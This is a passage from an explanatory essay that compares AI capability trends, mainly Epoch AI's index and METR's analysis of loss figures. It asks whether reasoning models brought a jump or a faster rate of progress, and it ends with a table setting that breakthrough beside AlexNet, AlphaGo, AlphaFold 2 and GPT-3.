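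In the same table, DeepSeek's V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, so reasoning training added 6.6 points to the same base, about a year of progress at the slower rate. Their 90 percent intervals do not overlap. But GPT-4.5, a very large model without this training, scored 137.6 in February 2025, one point above o1-mini. Reasoning training was therefore not necessary to reach o1-mini's level, though o1-mini reached it more than five months sooner.

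### A jump or a faster rate

After o1-mini, the index kept rising faster than its old pace of 6.4 points a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 148 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. Epoch AI puts the rate for the leading reasoning models at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

Epoch's fitted lines let us roughly separate the two effects. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the slower-rising line for other models. If the slower line had continued, the gap would have been about 18 points by June 2026. About a quarter of that gap was there at the start, and the rest came from faster progress. The slower line is a guess after February 2025, because Epoch counts every new model from then on as a reasoning model.

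Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more formally. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Two separate straight lines fitted best for three of four measures, with a one-off jump and two to three times faster progress for reasoning models. These were the index, a set of mathematics tests, and the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

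The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to check.

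The cause is also less certain than the faster rate. Companies began using written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, with progress of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after. If that date is right, progress sped up five months before o1, so o1 can't be the whole explanation.

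OpenAI's loss figures show yet another pattern. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the slower rate, loss falls by only about 0.09 over four years, roughly the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So loss probably changed little between GPT-4 and early 2026, while Epoch's index rose by about 30 points.

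This is possible because, as OpenAI points out, writing out reasoning steps greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. Progress on the index sped up in 2024 and showed no comparable change in 2026, at least up to September, while progress on loss sped up only in 2026. Somebody who picks the measure afterwards can find a break in either year, or avoid both. It counts in favor of the loss figures that OpenAI had been tracking this kind of measure for years, but outsiders could not see the figures until November 2026.

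### The five cases side by side

The table compares the four stories with AlexNet's. The leads are measured in different ways, so they give only a rough idea of which jumps were larger. The last column has the weakest evidence, because it records what happened when people tried similar inputs elsewhere, and nobody has collected those attempts systematically.

| Breakthrough | Lead over the earlier trend | Were the inputs necessary? | Did they arrive together? | Was it sudden? | Did similar inputs work elsewhere? |
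|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 3 to 6 years in top-5 error | Graphics chips in practice; the rest not fully tested | Chips and data, yes; method much older | Modestly in score, strongly in the field's methods | Widely in image recognition |
| AlphaGo (2015–2016) | At most 1 year; about 10 for the 2017 program | Human games were not | No, spread over more than a decade | Not at first, but clearly by 2017 | In other board games |
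| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 1 year, or over 20 on a longer trend | Structures yes, but perhaps far fewer | No, data probably came long before method | Yes, except against the 2016–2018 trend | Not at first for RNA |
| GPT-3 and ChatGPT (2020–2022) | None in loss | Transformer mainly for cost | Method and chips, yes; text older | Not in loss, very much so in public use | In loss, yes; in popularity, rarely |
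| Reasoning models (2024–2025) | 4 months to 2 years on Epoch's index | Human solutions were not | Method about a year before a good enough base model | A small jump, then a lasting faster rate | Quickly at other companies, mainly in mathematics and code |
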